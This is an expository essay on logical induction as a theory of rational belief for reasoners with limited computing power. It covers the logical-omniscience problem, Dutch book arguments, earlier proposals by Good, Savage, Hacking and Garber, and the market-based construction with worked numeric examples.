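# Logical Induction as a Theory of Rational Belief for Limited Reasoners: What It Solves and What It Leaves Open

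## The problem of rational belief with limited computing power

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to logical and mathematical statements it cannot yet prove or refute. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues set it out in *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the mathematics of intelligent agents. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as market prices and require, roughly, that no betting strategy computable by a fast program can win unlimited money at those prices while risking only a limited amount. The subject lies between formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief, and agent foundations, the study of what any agent would need to reason and choose well.

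The difficulty behind the theory appears even in simple questions. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the $10^{100}$th digit of pi. Nobody can compute it in a reasonable time, and most people, if they had to bet, would give each possible value a probability of about 1/10. Yet the digit is not random, because the definition of pi determines its value. Mathematicians hold many beliefs of this kind. For example, before anyone has tried any divisors, it is reasonable to give a large number N a probability of 1/ln N of being prime, which is about 1 in 230 for a number of a hundred digits.

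Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate such cases with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows which program the computer runs may still be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss they did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, which they can remove by looking at the coin but not by thinking. They may also be unsure because they have not worked out what the program does, for example if it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, and more thinking could remove it. Most practical questions involve both kinds. Probability theory has a well-developed treatment of empirical uncertainty but, on the face of it, none of logical uncertainty.

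### Why coherence requires logical omniscience

A set of probabilities is coherent when it agrees with the laws of probability and logic. Yuan gives three conditions that are enough to define coherence: a tautology has probability 1, equivalent statements have equal probabilities, and the probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B".

These conditions imply that $\Pr(A) \leq \Pr(B)$ whenever A implies B, because "A and B" is then equivalent to A, and the probability of B is the probability of A plus the probability of "B and not A", which cannot be negative. Now let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2 implies φ" is also true, and a long enough calculation would prove it. So coherence requires at least as much confidence in φ as in 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, and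 φ must have probability 0. Someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic therefore cannot coherently give φ the natural probability of 1/10. They must give it either 0 or 1, and only a calculation can show which is right.

Logical omniscience is the assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A coherent reasoner can be uncertain about a coin flip, or about a statement that its axioms neither prove nor disprove, but it must be certain about everything the axioms do prove or disprove, however long the proof.

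Bayes' theorem, the usual tool for revising beliefs, does not help here. To update on a theorem T, a Bayesian replaces the probability of each statement A with $\Pr(A \text{ and } T)/\Pr(T)$. A coherent reasoner already assigns T probability 1, so this ratio equals the old probability of A. Such a reasoner therefore never changes its beliefs by proving something, although that is the main way human mathematicians change theirs.

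The requirement is also far out of reach in practice, even for simpler kinds of belief. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* recounts, that merely checking about 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. The reason is that 140 independent statements can be true or false in $2^{140}$ combinations, about $1.4 \times 10^{42}$. (The encyclopedia describes these as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs; the large number counts the rows of a truth table.)

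### The Dutch book argument

The best-known arguments for such strict laws, published by Frank Ramsey in 1931 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937, are about betting. Suppose someone who gives a statement a probability of 60% will buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. If they give 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain, a bookmaker can sell them both tickets for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets that are each fair by the person's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. A Dutch book is possible exactly when a person's probabilities are incoherent, so Ramsey and de Finetti concluded that rational beliefs are coherent.

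Eells's *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) explains that the bookmaker need not know more about matters of fact than the victim does; logical and mathematical skill is enough. This apparent strength of the argument becomes a problem when the bets are about arithmetic. Suppose a reasoner prices the ticket on φ at 10 cents, and the bookmaker has computed the digit. If it is a 7, the bookmaker buys the ticket and the reasoner loses 90 cents. If it is anything else, the bookmaker sells the ticket and the reasoner loses 10 cents. Since the digit is the same in every possible state of the world, the loss was certain from the start, so this single bet counts as a Dutch book.

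A bookmaker who had peeked at a coin could beat a price of 50 cents just as easily, but nobody would call that price irrational, because the coin could have landed the other way. Under the argument, then, not knowing the digit is a failure of reason, while not knowing how the coin landed is only bad luck. Garrabrant and colleagues, who credit the observation to Eells, note that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. The reasoner is therefore sure to be safe only if it knows every logical fact.

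### From Good to Eells

Philosophers and statisticians saw the problem early. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) considered the claim that the millionth figure of pi is a 7. He remarked that a probability of about 1/10 is natural "at any rate for betting purposes", but admitted that his own theory ruled this out. He thought the problem mattered in practice, because applied mathematicians and chess players constantly assume things they consider very likely but have not proved. His remedy was to change the axiom that equivalent statements are equally probable, so that it applied only "if you have seen" that they are equivalent. With this change, discovering a contradiction in someone's beliefs shows that the beliefs are unreasonable now, but not that they were unreasonable before the discovery. However, Good's axiom gives no guidance on what to believe before the discovery.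 A reasoner who has not yet computed the digit may give the claim a probability of 1/10, but may equally well give it 99%.

In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for this cost, but he suspected, without being able to prove it, that any such theory would "entail paradox" (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* restores the passage from his draft because the published version contained a misprint). Good later tried to avoid the difficulty by imagining an accomplice who knows the digit and gives you only partial information, so that you are uncertain about what the accomplice knows. That uncertainty can be coherent, but according to the encyclopedia,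 it is no longer uncertainty about the digit.

*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) begins from Savage's question. As Eells describes it, Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility in the axioms with personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for you if you do not know it to be false. In Hacking's sense of "know", you can know p, know that p implies q, and know how to draw the inference, yet not know q because you never put the two together. The Dutch book argument changes accordingly, so that a fair bookmaker must not know more logic than you do, just as he must not have peeked at the coin.

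Eells thought this went much too far. If you have not noticed an incoherence in your beliefs, Hacking's bookmaker may not notice it either, and you count as rational. The theory requires only that you not know you are incoherent, so a person who never checked their beliefs would meet its standard.

In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed that a reasoner must be omniscient about truth-functional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") but may be ignorant of everything beyond it. Eells objected that this requires both too much and too little. The reasoner must recognise tautologies of any length, including ones that no human could check, yet need not accept "for all x, if x is F then x is F". Requiring omniscience about a richer logic would leave the same problem, because every such logic includes enormously complex truths and excludes trivial ones.

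Eells was interested in this debate because of the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published general relativity, yet the anomaly still counted in favour of the theory. On the standard account it could not, since evidence that already has probability 1 cannot raise the probability of anything. The obvious reply is that physicists did learn something new, namely that the theory implied the anomaly. But that is a logical fact, and only a reasoner who is not logically omniscient can learn it. Eells concluded from the failures of Hacking's and Garber's accounts that a rational person should have to recognise exactly those logical facts that are simple enough. He did not develop a measure of their complexity. Garrabrant and colleagues take their measure from computer science, restricting the bookmaker to strategies that a program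 can produce in polynomial time.

### An ideal to approximate or a norm to satisfy

One could respond that coherence was never meant for actual reasoners. Abram Demski, whose earlier work on probabilities for logical theories Garrabrant and colleagues draw on, says a theory of rationality can be either an ideal or a norm that a reasoner accepts and actually follows. An ideal is like a Carnot engine, since nobody can build a heat engine as efficient, but its efficiency is the limit for every real one. Demski thinks the ideal is useful but not enough, and that we should aim for standards that limited reasoners can fully satisfy, much as computer scientists judge whether a sorting algorithm is optimal by a bound that algorithms can actually reach.

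The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that physicists begin with models that leave out friction, and that a philosopher can likewise begin with a reasoner who has no limits and ask the rest of us to come as close as we can. But physicists then add friction back, while many philosophers treat the ideal as the finished theory. Some statisticians have also kept an ideal, coherence, as the standard and developed an index of how incoherent a set of beliefs is, which at least lets us compare imperfect reasoners.

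Demski worries that "as close as we can" is much less clear than it sounds. A limited reasoner cannot compute the ideal beliefs, so it cannot measure its distance from them. Copying only part of the ideal is also unsafe. For example, a reasoner might assign a 10% probability to each unknown digit being a 7. It knows that the coherent probability is either 0 or 1, so it rounds 10% down to 0. If a tenth of the digits are in fact 7s, its average distance from the coherent values falls from 0.18 to 0.10. The reasoner has improved by that measure, but it will now give away tickets that have a one in ten chance of paying a dollar.

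The question is how far logical induction provides a norm that limited reasoners can follow, and for which parts of their work. Demski considers it much closer to realistic agents than the advice to approximate a perfect Bayesian, but writes that a theory of logical uncertainty, including logical induction, "might not entirely solve this problem". Demski also notes that some inconsistencies do not look like logical uncertainty at first sight, and that logical uncertainty concerns belief, while the same difficulty arises for instrumental rationality, or choosing well given one's goals. For example, a theory of how to assign probabilities to claims about the digits of pi does not obviously tell people what to do when they find that their habits do not serve their aims.

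Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that earlier writers wanted from a logically uncertain reasoner. No computable method can have all of them. For example, a computable reasoner whose beliefs are coherent in the limit cannot always become certain of a general law once it has seen every instance. They prove that their algorithm satisfies formal versions of twelve of the properties, but concede that it is impractical and does not "think about what to think about".

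A reasoner with a deadline first needs to notice when its beliefs conflict. It could be certain both that a slow program outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1, correct itself only when the program finishes, and still count as coherent in the long run. A good theory should have it notice the conflict sooner. The reasoner must then resolve the conflict, but the laws of probability give little help. If it assigns the two claims 70% and 60%, there are infinitely many ways to bring the total down to 100%, and coherence alone doesn't determine which to choose. The reasoner also needs to learn patterns before it has proofs, so that it assigns 10% to each possible value of a remote digit and expects a program that has always produced even numbers to keep doing so. It must do all this in usable time, because beliefs that become reasonable only after an astronomical amount of thought are no use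 to someone who has to bet tonight. Savage's bettor must also decide whether the digit is worth computing or the effort would be better spent on something else. Finally, the beliefs have to support an action, which for the bettor means taking the bet, refusing it, or computing the digit first.

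## How logical induction sets its probabilities

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the single bets of the Dutch book argument with a market that runs day after day, where traders take the bookmaker's place.

### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

The reasoner's beliefs on any day are a list of prices. Each statement φ in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, has a share that pays a dollar if φ is true. The reasoner must buy and sell these shares at its own price, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ for day n. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, compares each statement to a stock that trades while a slow procedure reveals more theorems.

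Garrabrant and colleagues picture a person filling in a large spreadsheet with probabilities, with a row for every statement and a column for every day. The person has to write the probabilities down because it would otherwise be unclear what they already believe. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count when the sum is a long string of ones. The spreadsheet contains only what the person has worked out, not what they could work out with more effort. In the algorithm described below, each column has finitely many entries and a blank cell counts as a price of 0, so a price of 0 may mean only that no trader has bought or sold the statement yet.

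The proofs come from a deductive process, a computable procedure that releases more proved statements each day. Formally, it is a growing sequence of finite sets $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \subseteq \dots$, where $D_n$ contains the statements proved by day n. For example, $D_n$ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the natural numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The process could also be a shared database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The reasoner has to find good prices for statements before their proofs arrive.

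Until the deductive process settles a statement, the value of a share in it is uncertain, so the theory values the share in many possible worlds at once. A world is an assignment of true or false to every statement. The only requirements for a world to be plausible on day n are that it makes everything in $D_n$ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The set of these plausible worlds is written $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$. At first, some plausible worlds make both "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even" and "the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd" true, because these rules do not connect the two statements. Those worlds are ruled out once the deductive process has released enough to show that the statements exclude each other.

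The standard is this loose because no program can decide in general whether a world agrees with all of arithmetic, whereas a program can check finitely many truth values against finitely many released statements with a truth table. Unlike Garber's proposal, logical induction does not require the reasoner to recognise every tautology, because the truth-functional rules apply to the worlds used to value the shares, not to the prices. The reasoner may price "A and B" above A on a particular day and still be a logical inductor.

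### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a betting strategy. For each day n it supplies a list of statements and, for each one, a formula that gives the number of shares to buy at any prices the reasoner might choose. A negative number means selling. The day's trade has the form

$$T_n = \xi_1\,(\varphi_1 - \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_1)) + \dots + \xi_k\,(\varphi_k - \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_k)),$$

where each term means "buy $\xi_i$ shares of $\varphi_i$ at today's price". The formulas $\xi_i$ may use the prices of today and of earlier days, and may combine them with fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that can never divide by zero.

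Suppose a trader buys 3 shares of φ at 40 cents and sells 2 shares of ψ at 30 cents, paying a net 60 cents. The trader gains $2.40 if only φ is true, gains $0.40 if both are true, loses $0.60 if both are false, and loses $2.60 if only ψ is true. At the reasoner's own prices, the trade is worth zero, since 3 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 − 0.60 = 0. This holds for every trade, so the reasoner only makes bets that are fair by its own probabilities, as in the Dutch book argument.

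A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down its strategy for day n in time at most polynomial in n. The trader's computing time can increase every day, but it cannot double every day.

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce exploitation with the example of a reasoner that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader that buys one share of it every day. Suppose the deductive process releases "1 + 1 = 2" on day 10. By the end of day 9, the trader has spent $4.50 and could still lose it all, because the statement is false in some plausible world. From day 10 on, the statement is true in every plausible world, so the trader's ten shares, which cost $5, are worth $10. Each further day adds 50 cents to its profit, so its gains have no upper limit, even though it never risked more than $4.50.

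In general, let $\mathbb{W}(\dots)$ stand for the value of a trader's cash and shares in the world $\mathbb{W}$. A trader exploits the prices if the set

$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \leq n} T_i(\mathbb{P})\Big) \;:\; n \geq 1,\ \mathbb{W} \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \,\Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The set contains every plausible valuation of the trader's net worth on every day.

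The lower bound excludes traders that make money only by taking ever larger risks. Suppose a statement's price keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents, and a trader buys 10 shares at the low price and sells them at the high one, then repeats this with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. It profits on each round, but each time it holds a larger batch, there is a plausible world in which it loses more than ever before. Its possible losses therefore have no limit, so it does not exploit the prices. A trader that did the same with only one share at a time would exploit them.

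The definition uses plausible worlds rather than actual payments because some shares never pay out. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but cannot prove either φ or ψ alone. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars together. The trader is then at least 5 dollars ahead, even though arithmetic will never prove which statement is true. If the reasoner kept offering those prices, the trader could exploit the reasoner by repeating the purchase.

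### The criterion

The logical induction criterion is a single condition:

A sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process.

A logical inductor is any sequence of probability assignments that no fast program can exploit. A program exploits the assignments if its bets against them risk only a fixed amount of money but could win an unlimited amount.

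A bookmaker who has computed a remote digit of pi and found a 7 can still win 90 cents from a reasoner who priced "this digit is 7" at 10 cents, but that one limited gain no longer proves the reasoner irrational. To exploit the reasoner, the bookmaker would need an efficient program that keeps profiting from the reasoner's prices on digit after digit. If no such program exists, the reasoner can keep pricing such claims at 10 cents.

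The polynomial limit is a convenience. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the theory, that it is not crucial to the definition. If the definition admitted only traders that need at most $n^2$ steps on day n, the reasoner would face fewer traders and might run faster, but it would learn less, because it would have to correct only the mistakes those traders could find.

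### Why orders must change gradually with the price

The traders' orders depend on the prices, but to avoid exploitation, a reasoner must take the orders into account when it sets those prices. A statement about its own price shows how this circularity can cause trouble. Let χ be the statement "today's price of χ is below 50 cents". Logicians have a standard method for writing such statements in the language of arithmetic.

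Suppose a trader buys one share of χ whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. If the price is 49 cents, χ is true, and the trader has paid 49 cents for a share worth a dollar. If the price is 50 cents, χ is false, and the trader has received 50 cents for a worthless share. Whatever the price, the trader gains at least 50 cents. With a new statement of this kind every day, the trader would exploit any reasoner, so no reasoner could satisfy the criterion.

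Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require every order to be a continuous function of the prices, so it cannot jump. A trader may buy one share of χ at 49 cents or less and sell one share at 51 cents or more, but its order must change gradually between those prices. At 49.5 cents it buys half a share, and at exactly 50 cents it does nothing. The reasoner can then set the price at 50 cents. The statement χ is false at that price, but the trader gains nothing because it holds no shares.

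"Logical Induction" interprets the requirement that a trader's orders vary continuously with prices as a limit on how precisely the trader can read those prices. This restricts traders little in practice, because their orders can change as sharply as they like. A trader could buy at 49.99 cents and sell at 50.01, though at some price in between it would not trade.

### Limiting each trader's losses

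Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor by constructing one. Their algorithm sets each day's prices after it receives that day's trading strategies. Each strategy is a formula, so the algorithm can calculate what every trader would order at any given prices, then choose prices at which the traders gain almost nothing.

The algorithm needs a list of all efficiently computable traders. No program can determine in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so the algorithm instead lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and treats each pair as a trader. On day n, it runs a trader's program for at most as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program does not produce a valid strategy within that limit, the trader makes no trades that day. The list therefore contains all the efficiently computable traders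 and no others. Trader k starts trading on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any one day.

Before adding these traders together, the algorithm uses a subroutine called Budgeter to turn each one into a version that can lose at most b dollars. Without this limit, a foolish trader that loses a dollar a day would cancel out a clever one that gains a dollar a day. Their sum would gain nothing, so prices that are safe against the sum could still let the clever trader win for ever.

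Before each day's trade, Budgeter checks whether the trader's earlier trades ever left it b dollars or more in the red in a world that was plausible at the time. If so, Budgeter cancels all its further trades. Otherwise it multiplies the day's trade by

$$\min_{\mathbb{W} \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n)} \frac{1}{\max\left(1,\ \dfrac{-\mathbb{W}(T_n)}{b + \mathbb{W}(\text{earlier trades})}\right)}.$$

The denominator of the inner fraction is the money the trader still has in world $\mathbb{W}$, and the numerator is what it would lose there today. For example, suppose a trader with a budget of 5 dollars is already 3 dollars down in some plausible world, and its next trade would lose another 4 there. It has 2 dollars left, so Budgeter cuts the trade in half, unless another plausible world requires a larger cut. The uncut trade would have put the trader 7 dollars down, more than its budget, so Budgeter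 cancels all its trades from the next day on. If a trader never reaches its limit, the factor is always 1 and its trades go through unchanged.

The budget a trader needs depends on how late the proofs arrive. The trader described earlier buys a share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day at 50 cents. If the proof comes on day 10, a budget of 5 dollars is enough, because the trader is at most 4.50 dollars down. If the proof comes on day 20, Budgeter stops the 5-dollar version after day 10, but a 10-dollar version can keep trading until the proof arrives and then collect its gains. Nobody can know in advance how much a trader will need, so the algorithm includes a version of every trader for every whole-dollar budget.

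Budgeter is also the only part of the algorithm that uses the deductive process. A newly released proof affects prices indirectly, by removing plausible worlds and so changing how much money the traders have left. When the deductive process releases φ, traders that sold φ cheaply are now at a loss in every remaining world, and many of them run out of money. Traders that bought φ no longer have to allow for worlds in which their shares are worthless, so they can keep buying, which pushes the price up towards a dollar.

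### Adding the traders together

A second subroutine, TradingFirm, combines all these versions into one large trader. It gives trader k with a budget of b dollars the weight $2^{-k-b}$:

$$\text{TradingFirm}_n = \sum_{k \geq 1} \sum_{b \geq 1} 2^{-k-b} \cdot \text{Budgeter}_n(b, \text{trader } k).$$

Trader 3 with a budget of 4 dollars, for example, has a weight of 1/128. The weights of all the versions add up to 1. Each version can lose at most b dollars, so the firm as a whole can lose at most

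$$\sum_{k \geq 1} \sum_{b \geq 1} 2^{-k-b} \cdot b = 2$$

dollars, however badly its members trade.

A program can compute this sum even though it has infinitely many terms. On day n, only the first n traders are active. Each has made a limited number of trades of limited size, so the algorithm can calculate a budget that none of them could have used up. All versions of a trader with larger budgets make the same trade, so the algorithm can treat them as a single term.

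Oscar Cunningham, in a comment on Yuan's essay, calls the combined trader a "super-bookie" and points out that it is computable but not efficiently computable, because it has to simulate every trader on the list, including those whose running times are bounded only by very large polynomials. A logical inductor therefore does far more computation than any of the fast traders it withstands.

### Finding prices at which the firm gains almost nothing

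The last subroutine, MarketMaker, takes the firm's strategy for day n and looks for prices at which the resulting trade gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. This limit is 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on.

Such prices exist because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem concerns a solid cube of any number of dimensions, and it states that every continuous function from the cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. If the firm trades in m statements, a list of prices for them is a point in an m-dimensional cube, since each price lies between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues define a function that moves each price by the size of the firm's order:

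$$\text{new price of } \varphi = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ \text{old price of } \varphi + \text{shares of } \varphi \text{ ordered at the old prices})\big).$$

This function is continuous because the orders are continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem there are prices that it leaves unchanged. If the firm buys φ at those prices, φ must already cost a dollar, because otherwise the function would raise its price. Likewise, if the firm sells φ, the price must already be 0. If the price is between 0 and a dollar, the firm doesn't trade φ. The firm can't profit in any world from these trades, because a share never pays more than a dollar or less than 0.

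Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the prices exist but gives no method for finding them, and applying the function repeatedly may not find them. With the trader in χ from above and a starting price of 30 cents, the price jumps to a dollar, then to 0, then back to a dollar, and never reaches the fixed point at 50 cents. The exact prices may also be irrational numbers, which a program could not write down. MarketMaker therefore goes through all lists of fractions one by one. For each list, it calculates the firm's gain under every combination of truth values for the m statements, and it stops at the first list for which no gain exceeds $2^{-n}$. The search must end because the firm's gain changes continuously with the prices, so fractions close enough to the fixed point will pass the test. The search is slow because MarketMaker must check all $2^m$ combinations of truth values for every list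 it tries.

A simplified example shows how the three subroutines work together. Imagine that there are only two traders and that on day n both trade in the statement "the nth digit of pi is a 7", which the deductive process settles a day later. When the price is p, trader 1 orders 0.3 − p shares and trader 2 orders 0.1 − p. In effect, trader 1 bets that the right price is 30 cents and trader 2 that it is 10 cents. Over all its budgets together trader 1 has a weight of 1/2, and trader 2 has a weight of 1/4. Their weighted orders cancel when

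$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 - p) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.1 - p) = 0,$$

which gives a price of about 23 cents.

If a tenth of the digits are 7s, trader 1 pays 23 cents for shares that are worth 10 cents on average. It loses just under a cent per digit, so it is a dollar down after roughly 110 digits. Budgeter then stops the version of trader 1 with a 1-dollar budget, which held half of trader 1's weight. This leaves trader 1 with a weight of 1/4, and the price falls to 20 cents. Each further dollar it loses halves its weight again. After it has lost 5 dollars, the price is about 11 cents, provided that trader 2 has kept all its budgets. The price improves because the trader that was wrong about the 7s loses money, without any part of the algorithm counting them.

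### Why no trader can exploit the prices

Each day, the algorithm computes the firm's strategy from the earlier prices and passes it to MarketMaker, which sets the new prices. The proof that these prices meet the criterion assumes, for contradiction, that some efficiently computable trader exploits them.

This trader is somewhere on the list, say at number k. The firm ignores its first k − 1 days, but these can change its winnings only by a limited amount. Its possible losses are limited, so there is some whole number b for which a budget of b dollars never restricts it. If this version has gained G dollars in some plausible world, then the firm's worth in that world is at least

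$$2^{-k-b} \cdot G - 2$$

dollars, because all its other members together cannot lose more than 2. If G can grow without limit, so can the worth of the firm. But MarketMaker allows the firm at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars over all time, which is never more than 1. Hence G cannot grow without limit, and the trader does not exploit the prices after all.

The same inequality limits what each version of a trader can win. Since the firm's worth never exceeds 1 dollar, G is at most $3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$. Trader 3 with a budget of 4 dollars can never be more than 384 dollars ahead. For trader 100 with a budget of 1 dollar, the limit is about $7.6 \times 10^{30}$ dollars. The criterion allows both sums because they are finite, but the size of the second suggests how long the algorithm might take to correct a mistake that only a trader far down the list would exploit.

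This algorithm is only one way to design such a reasoner. *Bounded Oracle Induction*, an essay that rebuilds the theory on different foundations, replaces MarketMaker's search with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program itself consults the oracle. Each trader spreads a dollar over possible worlds instead of buying shares, and receives its stake on the real world divided by the market's probability for that world. Suppose the market gives B a probability of 25%, and a trader bets only on worlds in which B is true, in proportion to the market's probabilities. If B is true, the trader gets back 4 dollars, the same as if it had bought a dollar's worth of B at 25 cents a share. The market's beliefs are a probability distribution over worlds, so they obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day. The essay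 gives theorems that no trader within a set time limit exploits this market, but it leaves open, as a conjecture, whether all the other good properties of logical inductors carry over.

### Traders that correct a single fault

A trader can profit without estimating how likely a statement is to be true. Traders 1 and 2 in the example about pi each assumed a frequency for the digit 7, but one strategy that Garrabrant and colleagues describe uses only prices. It compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the other, in amounts equal to the difference. If the prices are 60 and 70 cents, it buys a tenth of a share at 60 and sells a tenth of a share at 70. The two statements have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the shares cancel out and the trader keeps one cent whether φ is true or false. The strategy applies only to these two statements.

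A trader can ignore almost all statements and still influence the few prices it can improve, because TradingFirm only adds up the traders' orders. One trader might check that the prices for the ten possible values of a digit add up to a dollar, and another that the price for "the digit is even" equals the total for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Neither needs any information about the digit's value. Many other learning methods require each hypothesis to predict everything. A Bayesian who weighs several theories, for example, needs a probability from every theory for every observation.

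A trader can also use connections that nobody has proved. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the theory's inventors, gives an example in the discussion below Yuan's essay. Suppose two lists contain difficult statements about different kinds of mathematical object, and statements at the same place in the two lists are usually either both true or both false. A trader that can write out both lists quickly can profit whenever the prices of a matching pair differ for no good reason, and its trades push those prices together. Benson-Tilsen adds that if mathematicians make creative guesses by a procedure that a fast program could follow, a trader could use that procedure too, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate as the guesses. The mathematician Mike Shulman replied that few of the analogies mathematicians use can be written as matching lists of this kind. If he is right, whether the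 prices reflect the other analogies depends on whether a fast program could follow the mathematicians' procedure.

It is also hard to explain why a logical inductor gives a statement a particular probability. The probability is a price at which the weighted orders of many programs nearly cancel, and most of those programs have nothing to do with the statement's subject. Garrabrant and colleagues concede in their 2017 paper that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", and they leave open whether there is a more principled account of how a single inference should change a probability.

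## How an inconsistency is noticed and corrected

Suppose a reasoner prices a statement φ at 50 cents and its negation at 30 cents. A trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents. Exactly one of the two statements is true in every plausible world, so the pair pays a dollar, and the trader gains 20 cents without knowing anything about φ. At prices of 70 and 50 cents, the trader would sell both and gain the same amount.

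Violating any law of coherence allows a trade like this, because each law implies that some combination of shares has a known value or minimum value. For example, a share of "A and B" plus a share of "A and not B" is always worth the same as a share of A. If the reasoner prices A at 60 cents and the two parts at 50 and 20, a trader can buy A, sell both parts and keep 10 cents. In this theory, noticing an inconsistency means finding a set of shares whose total price conflicts with what the set must be worth.

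The trade carries some risk if the statements are related only through arithmetic. For example, "this digit of pi is even" and "this digit of pi is odd" are both false in some early plausible worlds, and a trader that bought the pair for 80 cents loses 80 cents in those worlds. With a budget of 5 dollars, it can hold only six such pairs at a time. It can't safely buy more until the pair is worth a dollar in every plausible world.

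In both cases, the trade doesn't determine which price was wrong, because the trader has no more profit to make once the two prices add up to a dollar, whatever the individual prices are.

### Savage's complaint

Before logical induction, Savage (1972) had already listed this gap in *The Foundations of Statistics* among the shortcomings of his own theory, which treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. People can use the theory to detect inconsistencies in their beliefs, but it "gives no guidance for choosing" among the many ways to remove them. Savage added that logic has the same limitation, since it requires us to amend inconsistent beliefs without specifying how.

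Savage's example is a person who considers all 32 possible sequences of five coin tosses equally probable, but also thinks that four or five heads is more probable than heads on both of the first two tosses. These opinions conflict because six of the sequences contain four or five heads, a probability of 6/32, while eight begin with two heads, a probability of 8/32. Savage would keep the equal probabilities and give up the comparison, and he expected his readers to do the same. But he saw nothing in the example, as formally stated, to justify this choice.

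Savage thought that we feel "sure" of some probabilities and "unsure" of others, and that we correct an inconsistency by changing the unsure ones. He complained that neither his theory nor anything else he knew of made this idea less vague. One could try to express sureness with second-order probabilities, such as a 90% probability that the probability of rain is above one half. Savage reported Max Woodbury's objection that if an event's probability is itself uncertain, we can average over its possible values, which brings back the single probability that second-order probabilities were meant to replace. Savage also feared that second-order probabilities would require third-order ones, and so on without end.

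### A worked repair

A market is one way to define precisely how sure a reasoner is. The one-day example below is invented and simplified. It keeps the idea that prices settle where the traders' orders cancel, but leaves out budgets and proofs.

Let a be the price of φ in dollars and b the price of "not φ". Some traders have an opinion about φ and together order 3(0.5 − a) shares of it. They want to buy below 50 cents and sell above. Others have an opinion about "not φ" and order 0.3 − b shares. An arbitrageur, a trader that profits from prices that don't fit together, orders L(1 − a − b) shares of each statement, where L is a number that measures how strongly it reacts to a gap. The orders cancel when

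$$3(0.5 - a) + L(1 - a - b) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad (0.3 - b) + L(1 - a - b) = 0.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives b − 0.3 = 3(a − 0.5). The price of "not φ" therefore moves three times as far as the price of φ, whatever the value of L. Solving for both prices gives:

| L | Price of φ | Price of "not φ" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
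| 30 | 0.549 | 0.446 | 0.995 |
| Very large | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The arbitrageur has no view on which price is wrong and buys equally many shares of each statement. The price of φ rises less because the arbitrageur has to buy 0.03 shares from the traders who think it should be 50 cents to raise it by a cent. Raising the price of "not φ" by a cent takes only 0.01 shares. A price of 30 cents for "not φ" amounts to a price of 70 cents for φ, so the final price of φ is the average of 50 and 70 cents with weights 3 and 1, which is 55 cents.

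When L is 3, the arbitrageur buys 0.12 shares of each statement and gains about half a cent whether φ is true or false. The traders with opinions together lose exactly this much. If a new pair of statements with the same prices came up every day, these traders would lose a dollar in about 208 days. In the full algorithm, two effects close the gap. Such losses use up the traders' budgets, and the arbitrageur can react more strongly every day, for example by setting L equal to the day number. Its budget never restricts it because it risks nothing when it trades a statement against its negation.

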